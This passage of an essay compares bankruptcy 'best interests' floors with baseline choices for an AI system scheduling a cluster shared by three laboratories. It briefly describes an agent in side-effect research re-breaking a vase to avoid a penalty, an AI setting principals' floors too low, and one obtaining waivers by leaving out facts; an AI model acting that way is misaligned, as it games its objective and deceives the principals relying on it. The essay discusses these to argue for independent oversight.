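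Compensation removes the holdout problem, because a creditor who proves a shortfall receives money but can't stop the rescue. But it works only if somebody solvent can pay. An industry fund can pay for a bank, but the example company has no such fund, and by the time a creditor won its case the money might be gone. Creditors also have to trust an estimate made after the deal can no longer be undone.

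### Debtors that nobody can break up

Some debtors provide essential services, so an ordinary liquidation isn't a realistic alternative. Under English law, a court can't order the winding-up of a water company, so the relevant alternative for Thames Water's lenders was a special administration that would keep the service running.

For railroads, section 1173 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code compares what each creditor and owner would receive under the plan with what they would receive if all the operating lines were sold and the proceeds distributed under Chapter 7. The House report explained that a railroad can't sell its assets for scrap to pay its creditors, so the test has to use its value as a going concern. The section's wording makes no exception for creditors or owners who accept the plan.

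This can raise the floor a lot. If the example company were a railroad whose lines would sell for $95m after costs, the bank would take $50m and the unsecured creditors would have a floor of $45m, or about 56 cents on the dollar instead of 12.5. The floor would then include most of the surplus, leaving little to bargain over. The price is hard to estimate, though, because there may be very few buyers for a whole railroad.

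Cities need a different minimum because creditors can't force a city to be sold. Section 943(b)(7) requires a city's plan to be feasible and "in the best interests of creditors", but here the phrase doesn't refer to liquidation value. The sponsors of the 1978 Code referred judges to two older cases for its meaning, one about a drainage district and the other about an irrigation district, and expected judges to make detailed findings. The 1978 Senate report, discussing a related test, suggested comparing a city's revenues with its spending, "taking into account the taxing power" and whether higher taxes were necessary and feasible.

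Judges have often compared a city's plan with dismissing the case, which would leave creditors to sue separately and compete for tax revenue. This resembles the eighty suppliers' race, except that the city keeps collecting taxes afterwards. The test for cities also refers to "creditors" rather than to each holder, which is closer to the 1874 phrase than to modern Chapter 11. A judge can therefore approve a plan that is better for creditors generally even if one well-placed creditor would do better in the race.

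Puerto Rico couldn't use the chapter for cities, so Congress passed a separate law, PROMESA, in 2016. Under section 314(b)(6), a plan must also be in the best interests of creditors, but the court is required to consider whether remedies under the territory's own laws and constitution would bring creditors more than the plan would. The statute therefore includes the dismissal comparison, but only as a factor to consider. Such remedies are hard to value. A bondholder might have a constitutional right to be paid ahead of other spending, but a government already short of money for schools and hospitals may not be able to honor it.

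### The regimes compared

| Regime | Imagined alternative | Who is protected | When the comparison happens | If the minimum is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 11 | Chapter 7 liquidation | Each holder in an impaired class who has not accepted | Before confirmation, using effective-date values | The court can't confirm the plan |
| English restructuring plan | Whatever is most likely if the plan fails | Every member of a dissenting class | Before the court approves the plan | The court can't impose the plan on that class |
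| Directive 2019/1023 | Liquidation or the next-best alternative, as each country chooses | Each dissenting creditor | At confirmation, if a creditor objects | The court refuses the plan; after a successful appeal, some countries may allow compensation |
| EU bank resolution | Ordinary insolvency on the day of intervention | Each affected shareholder and creditor | After the intervention | Compensation from an industry fund |
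| Dodd-Frank Act | Chapter 7 liquidation without the FDIC | Each creditor | While the FDIC winds up the company | The creditor can take its claim to court |
| Railroads, section 1173 | Sale of all operating lines | Each creditor and owner | Before confirmation, using effective-date values | The court can't confirm the plan |
| Cities, section 943(b)(7) | Not fixed by statute; often dismissal of the case | Creditors as a group | Before confirmation | The court can't confirm the plan |
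| Puerto Rico, section 314(b)(6) | Remedies under the territory's own laws and constitution | Creditors as a group | Before confirmation | No automatic bar, but the court must weigh it before finding the plan in creditors' best interests |

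## Choosing a baseline for an AI system with several principals

Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, share a computing cluster, and an AI system decides who uses it and when. The laboratories are the system's principals, the parties it acts for. They all want the cluster to produce as much value as possible, but each also wants some assurance that the others won't gain at its expense.

A rule modeled on the best-interests test would have the system choose the policy that best serves an objective the laboratories have agreed on, while giving each laboratory that hasn't consented to the policy at least a floor. Let $W(\pi)$ measure how well policy $\pi$ serves the joint objective, let $u_i(\pi)$ be what principal $i$ receives, and let $b_i$ be its floor. The system then solves

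$$\max_\pi \; W(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(\pi) \ge b_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ who has not consented.}$$

The AI research described below concerns floors and bargaining in general. The lessons drawn from bankruptcy are inferences, not results that the researchers claim.

### Why weights don't guarantee a floor

A simpler proposal is to give each principal a weight and have the system maximize the weighted sum of their utilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied this for two parties, such as two nations or a couple with a domestic robot, who might obtain a machine to act for both. He wanted a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off. If the machine can randomize between policies, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of the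 parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs.

But a policy that serves the first party and ignores the second is also Pareto optimal, because it maximizes a sum in which the second party has a weight of zero. Critch therefore listed "BATNA dominance" as an open problem, and ranked it the easiest of six. The problem is to ensure that the policy gives each party at least as much as its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) would.

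Better weights don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the best schedule for the cluster produces 120 units of value a month, which the laboratories can divide in any way by paying each other. With equal weights, every division has the same weighted sum, including one that gives A all 120 units. If A's weight is even slightly higher than the others', A must get everything. No set of weights singles out a division such as 60, 40 and 20. In Critch's geometric terms, the boundary of the achievable outcomes can have flat sides, and weights can't single out a point within one. He suggested altering the utility functions slightly so that the boundary curves.

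In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that repeatedly chooses between two options, and they measure each person's welfare against a random choice. Their "harm-bounded alignment" includes the floor directly by maximizing total weighted welfare subject to a minimum for each person. They prove that the solution also maximizes a second weighted sum of welfare, which gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum.

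That result is useful, but the second set of weights can leave the same ties. Suppose A starts with a weight of 1.2 and the other laboratories with 1, and the floors are 50, 30 and 10. The best policy that respects the floors gives A 80 units, B 30 and C 10. The extra weights for B and C are 0.2 each, so all three now have a weight of 1.2 and every division ties again. The right answer is only one of the tied divisions, so the system still has to check the floors to find it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which concerns whose feedback a developer should collect on a limited budget, proves a similarly worded result, that suitable weights exist for which "at least one maximizer" meets every subgroup's minimum, but other maximizers may not.

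Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their method to recorded choices, including those of 2,387 people who compared language model responses. Maximizing total welfare left some people worse off than a random choice would have, as did reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, which pools everyone's ratings. Harm-bounded alignment kept everyone at or above the chosen floor, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mostly because a few people's floors were hard to meet. These calculations use existing data and assume that preferences are linear in a fixed set of features, so they don't show how well a deployed system would protect people.

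### One cluster and three baselines

If the principals can pay each other, the floor and the division of the surplus are separate choices. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves this for payments that sum to zero. An outcome that maximizes total welfare leaves nobody below the baseline exactly when each party receives its baseline plus a non-negative share of the total gain. For the cluster,

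$$x_i = b_i + \eta_i\left(120 - \sum_j b_j\right), \qquad \eta_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \eta_i = 1.$$

The baseline determines $b_i$, and a separate rule has to determine the shares $\eta_i$. The simplest rule is an equal split, but even then the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

Suppose A could get 50 units a month without the partnership because it can rent another machine cheaply, while B could get 30 and C 10. If the laboratories kept the cluster but switched off the AI system, an ordinary scheduler would give them equal time, worth 30 units each. Suppose also that A controls a network that B and C would need if the partnership ended. A could threaten to cut them off, which would leave them with 5 units each and A no worse off.

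| Baseline | Floors for A, B, C | Surplus | Final division |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each laboratory on its own | 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 60, 40, 20 |
| The AI system switched off | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 40, 40, 40 |
| After A's threat | 50, 5, 5 | 60 | 70, 25, 25 |

All three divisions use the full 120 units, and each leaves every laboratory better off than under that row's baseline. But C's 20 units in the first row are fewer than the 30 it would get with the system switched off, and A's 40 units in the second row are fewer than the 50 it could get on its own. The laboratories could agree on what the cluster is worth and still disagree about whether a policy makes anyone worse off, if they use different baselines.

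With an equal split of the surplus, each laboratory receives 40 units plus the difference between its baseline and the average baseline. If A convinces the others that it could get 59 units on its own instead of 50, it receives 66 instead of 60, and B and C each lose three. Critch warned that a party might exaggerate its alternative to get better terms.

The threat costs B 15 units compared with the first row, but C gains five, even though C's floor falls from 10 to 5. The threat worsens B's alternative so much that the measured surplus doubles, and C gets a third of the increase. C might therefore have little interest in helping B resist, although both would do better with the system switched off.

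### The previous allocation

Using last month's allocation as the baseline doesn't distinguish losses the system causes from losses that would have happened anyway, although it has the advantage that everyone can look it up.

Researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to stop AI agents from doing unnecessary damage while performing a task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalized an agent according to how much the world differed from a baseline state. If the baseline was the starting state, the agent had an incentive to prevent every irreversible change, including changes other people wanted. In a simulated sushi restaurant, for example, an agent that only had to cross the room would take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

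Suppose a supplier discontinues the software that C runs on the cluster, so C's computing time becomes less valuable. If the floor were based on last month's value, the system would have to compensate C at the expense of A and B. The laboratories might want to insure each other against such bad luck, but that would be a separate promise from protecting C against the system's own decisions.

A past allocation can also be unfair. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests that developers could use methods that balance the welfare of different groups "rather than preserving a baseline." Floors still allow some rebalancing. If the floors are 50, 30 and 10, the joint objective can favor C, so that C gets all 30 units of surplus and ends up with 40. But the laboratories can't each get 40, because A's floor is 50. If the principals think A's old share was itself unfair,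 they shouldn't use it as A's floor.

### What each principal could get alone

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach. The systems would simulate a negotiation when the stakes justify the effort and follow simpler rules when they don't. The paper uses bargaining theory's usual baseline, the disagreement point, so everyone should expect to do better under the agreement than under their best outside option. The agreement must also be free of deception, manipulation and coercion.

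Levine and colleagues suggest measuring the benefit of an arrangement by multiplying the parties' gains over a "non-cooperative baseline", as in Nash's solution. The formula is safe only if the system first excludes arrangements under which somebody loses, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If A, B and C have baselines of 50, 30 and 10, an equal split of the surplus gives a product of 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. Giving all 120 units to C produces (−50) × (−30) × 110, or 165,000. They clearly don't intend that result, since their definition of mutual benefit requires everyone to gain, but a programmer who implemented the product without the exclusion would get it.

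When there are more than two principals, "alone" can also be ambiguous, because it could mean each principal acting separately or some of them acting together without the rest. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studied compromises among agents that cannot communicate. In one example, three players would receive 5, 5 and 15 if each acted separately, and a deal among all three could give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two could get 8 each by making a deal between themselves, which would leave the third with 5, so they have no reason to accept 6. No outcome gives both of them at least 8 and the third player at least 15.

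The third player's floor is therefore 15 if nobody cooperates, or 5 if the other two cooperate without it. Treutlein proposed an alternative that assumes the others may make deals among themselves, even ones that hurt the player left out, but won't waste value just to punish it. In this example, that gives every player a floor of 5. This floor is low, but the other two players have no obligation to forgo cooperation for the third player's benefit. Before the laboratories use "acting alone" as their baseline, they would need to decide whether C's alternative assumes that A and B keep working together.

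### The system doing nothing

Switching the system off is the closest equivalent to a Chapter 7 liquidation, because it is one shared outcome that doesn't depend on how well each principal bargains. But "doing nothing" is hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues considered two meanings of inaction for a whole task, one in which the agent was never switched on and one in which it is on but takes an action that has no effect.

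They used the second meaning, which removed the problem with the sushi but created another. In a second test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline world, where the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counted as a continuing side effect. This gave the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

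They then changed the baseline to compare each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent could save the vase, incur any penalty once and then leave the vase alone. But this baseline can miss delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken at the next step, and by the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. To address this, they simulated the future twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state without it, assuming that the agent does nothing more in either case.

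A floor that the laboratories recalculate every month would have the same weakness. Suppose the system moves C's data into a format that only the shared cluster can read. C loses nothing this month, but its floor falls from 30 units a month to 10, because that is all it would now have if the system were switched off. This happens even though every monthly decision passes the test. Borrowing before a bankruptcy filing can lower creditors' floors in the same way. Simulating both futures would reveal the problem if the simulation ran far enough ahead.

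Krakovna and colleagues also argued for a penalty instead of a strict constraint. A ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. A penalty is sensible for side effects, but it would defeat the purpose of a floor. Suppose a schedule raises total value by 10 units and leaves C five units below its floor. If the system subtracts one unit for each unit of shortfall, it will still choose that schedule. The system would then be weighing C's loss against other people's gains, as the 1874 phrase "all concerned" may have allowed.

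The choice of default also affects what counts as harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) discusses whether Alice harms Bob by deciding not to give him her golf clubs. He would be better off if she did, but most people would say that she merely failed to benefit him. We can make this distinction by comparing her decision with a default of keeping the clubs, but not by comparing it with every action open to her. Similarly, if B gets 35 units under one policy and would have got 45 under another, it can claim to have been harmed only if it was entitled to more than 35 by default.

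### Threats

The threat baseline would reward A for its control over the network. Treutlein gives a two-player example in which this kind of bargaining leaves one player worse off than having no agreement. If the players act independently, each receives 3. The second player can threaten an action that would cut the first player's payoff to −3 and its own to 2. With those threatened payoffs as the baseline, the Nash solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75.

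He concludes that a party assessing its gains from a deal shouldn't treat a threatened outcome as the disagreement point. That seems right for a shared AI system too, because otherwise the principals would have a reason to invest in ways of hurting each other, possibly well before they disagree about anything.

But to exclude threats, the laboratories need a way to recognize them. Cutting B and C off from A's network is a threat if they have a contract to use it, but looks more like an ordinary outside option if A has been letting them use it for free and would stop. Treutlein, citing earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, notes that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on a default outcome. So a rule against threats can't replace a baseline, because the laboratories need to know what each of them is entitled to before they can apply the rule.

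### Floors that cannot all be met

In a shared AI system, it would often be impossible to meet every principal's floor at once. Chapter 11 avoids this problem because the floors for individual creditors come from a single imagined liquidation, so they can't add up to more than it would raise. If no plan can meet them, the case can usually move to Chapter 7 for an actual liquidation.

The floors for an AI system's principals might be based on separate hypotheticals that can't all be true at once. Each laboratory could claim the 60 units a month it would get if the other two stopped using the cluster, for a total of 180. Similarly, each of the eighty suppliers in a race for assets might claim to be among the first ten. Historical baselines can also add up to more than is available, for instance if the laboratories received 60, 50 and 40 units last year and the cluster now produces only 120.

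It seems safest to take all the floors from one outcome that the system could bring about. The main floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest can always be met for this reason. One guarantees that nobody does worse than under random choices, and the system can always choose at random. Another is the highest minimum that the system could guarantee to everyone at once, which is achievable by definition. But a floor that can always be met can still protect people from the wrong thing. The laboratories would never schedule their cluster at random, so a guarantee that they do no worse than under random scheduling gives them little protection.

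They might try to avoid choosing a baseline by giving each laboratory the higher of its two floors without threats. A would get 50 units, B 30 and C 30, for a total of 110, which leaves 10 to spare. This would fail if the cluster were worth only 105 units.

When there isn't enough to meet every floor, somebody has to decide who bears the shortfall. Suppose A, B and C have floors of 60, 50 and 40, but only 120 units are available. Cutting each floor by the same percentage gives them 48, 40 and 32, while cutting each by the same amount gives them 50, 40 and 30. A prefers the second method and C the first, so the principals should choose a method before they know who will benefit.

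More resources can sometimes solve the problem. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) analyzes environmental policies and sets a minimum for a low-poverty group: it must benefit at least as much as it would under a policy that maximizes total welfare on a 20% budget. A fair policy could meet this minimum only with a budget of at least 30%. Even then, the disparity between groups was larger than under the fair policy without the minimum. A minimum for a group that is already doing well can therefore require a larger budget and also work against the purpose of a fair policy.

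### What the laboratories could borrow from Chapter 11

Congress fixed the Chapter 7 comparison in 1978, before anyone knew whom it would favor in a particular case. The laboratories could likewise choose their baseline when they buy the system. If they wait until they know their alternatives, A will argue for what each could get alone and C for the ordinary scheduler. A fixed baseline can become outdated, especially if one laboratory's needs change, so the laboratories might also set dates for reviewing it. Between those dates, a laboratory would gain nothing by threatening the others or exaggerating its outside options.

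Choosing the baseline early also takes the decision away from the system. A system that estimates the floors while maximizing the joint objective is like a company that prepares its own liquidation analysis, since lower estimates give it more policies to choose from. Even if the system doesn't intend to cheat, when it searches thousands of schedules and its estimates contain errors, the schedules that look best will include many for which it has underestimated somebody's floor or overestimated what they will receive.

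This is a reason to let principals challenge the estimates, as creditors can. C would need to see what the system assumed about the ordinary scheduler, and someone other than C should have the burden of showing that the comparison is right. Independent evidence would also help: A could support its claim to 50 units with a written quote for renting the other machine, much as auction prices help check a liquidation analysis.

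But the principals hold some of the relevant information and may not share it honestly. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) models a search for contracts that maximize one party's utility while giving the other at least a set minimum. It treats the result as an upper limit on what completely honest negotiators could achieve, because parties with private information generally have reasons to withhold it. So a procedure for challenging estimates must account for both a system that may set the floors too low and principals who want them too high.

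The laboratories would also have to decide whether to protect individuals, as Chapter 11 does, or only groups. A principal such as laboratory B may have many members, and a floor for B as a whole may not protect each of them. If the floor for ten researchers is an average of 30 units, a policy could meet it by giving nine of them 33 and the tenth only 3. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) traces the losses that can remain under a group guarantee to two sources, disagreement within the group and a limit on how far training can move the model from a reference model. The loss from disagreement is small when the members of a group want similar things, so it helps to choose groups carefully.

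Individual floors protect the tenth researcher better, but the data on language-model responses suggest that they can require large sacrifices. They can also bring back the holdout problem. If a policy benefits ninety-nine people by one unit each and leaves the hundredth five units worse off, the others can give that person five units and still come out 94 ahead. A language model that must answer everyone the same way may be unable to compensate anyone. The hundredth person's floor could then block the policy, so it seems reasonable to reserve individual floors for serious losses when no compensation is possible.

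### When the claims aren't in money

The cluster example assumes that the laboratories can measure value in the same units and transfer it, but principals often care about things that have no common scale, such as privacy, speed or the tone of a message. Creditors' claims are much easier to compare because they are amounts of money.

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, consider a mediator who knows which direction each party wants to move in but not how much it would gain. They prove that no method using only this information can always find the Nash solution. In their example, two parties choose a point between 0 and 1, where the first wants 0 and the second wants 1. If each party's loss is the square of its distance from its favorite point, the Nash solution is in the middle. If the first party's loss is instead the fourth power of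 the distance, the solution moves, but that party still ranks every point in the same order, so a mediator who sees only the preferred directions can't tell the two cases apart.

A floor requires less information than the Nash solution. The system needs to know only whether a principal prefers the proposed policy to the baseline, and the answer doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the principal's preferences. So the floor may still be usable when claims aren't in money, even if nobody can say what an equal split of the surplus would mean. This works best when the baseline is a concrete outcome that the principal has experienced, such as the old scheduler. The principal can still lie, answering "no" until it gets a better offer.

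The system also has to check the floor separately, because the method that Gupta and colleagues propose doesn't use what the parties would get without a deal. The method gives more influence to parties who are further from their favorite outcomes, and in the example it settles on the midpoint. If the first party would rather walk away than accept any point above 0.3, the midpoint leaves that party worse off than it would be with no agreement.

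### Repeated decisions

A scheduling system makes new decisions all the time, unlike a bankruptcy case, which ends with one plan. The system's principals therefore have to decide over what period the floor applies.

A monthly floor is simple but can rule out valuable projects. If C's floor is 10 units a month, B can never have the whole cluster for a month, even if C would get 20 units the month after. A yearly floor of 120 units allows this exchange. But it also lets the system give C 20 units a month from January to June and nothing for the rest of the year. If C's low months come first, C is in effect lending units to the others and needs some security in case the partnership ends before it gets them back.

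A single decision may be impossible to judge by itself. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proves that who should receive something under an egalitarian rule can depend on how the rule treats every other case. For example, giving tonight's computing time to A might be unfair if A has had most nights this month, but fair otherwise.

Different beliefs about the future cause a further problem. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each of them expects 27, compared with 20 from sharing. The paper shows that, in general, when principals have different beliefs, a Pareto optimal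 system gives more priority over time to those whose beliefs better predict its observations.

Now suppose Alice and Bob each have a floor of 20, the value of half the cake. The bet satisfies both floors by their own estimates, but one of them will end up with nothing. Someone who thought the two colors equally likely would calculate an expected value of 15 each, below both floors. If Alice and Bob knowingly accept the bet, there is little reason to stop them, just as creditors can waive their own floors. But a system that makes such bets for principals who haven't agreed to them should probably use a common estimate, as a bankruptcy court does. Otherwise a principal could lose the protection of its floor just because it was overconfident.

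### Who enforces the floor, and whether the alternative is real

If an AI system itself checks whether its policies meet each principal's floor, no one independent does the bankruptcy judge's job, so the laboratories would need a person or an independent program with the power to block a policy. They would also need a procedure for consent, since a principal can waive its floor. A system that negotiates with its principals could obtain waivers by leaving out facts that might lead them to refuse. This is one reason to keep Levine and colleagues' condition that an agreement be free of deception and manipulation.

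The threat of liquidation is credible because Chapter 7 exists and trustees use it regularly. The ordinary scheduler is a credible alternative only while it still works. After several years with the AI system, the laboratories may have deleted the old software, lost the staff who understood it and built their work around the new schedules. Each laboratory's floor might still be 30 units on paper, but nobody could deliver those units.

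They could guard against this by running the ordinary scheduler for a day every few months. They would lose some value on that day, and it might not be typical, especially if the laboratories knew about the test in advance and rearranged their work. But the test would show whether the fallback still worked, and it would provide a measurement of what each laboratory receives with the system off, which creditors in a hypothetical liquidation almost never have.
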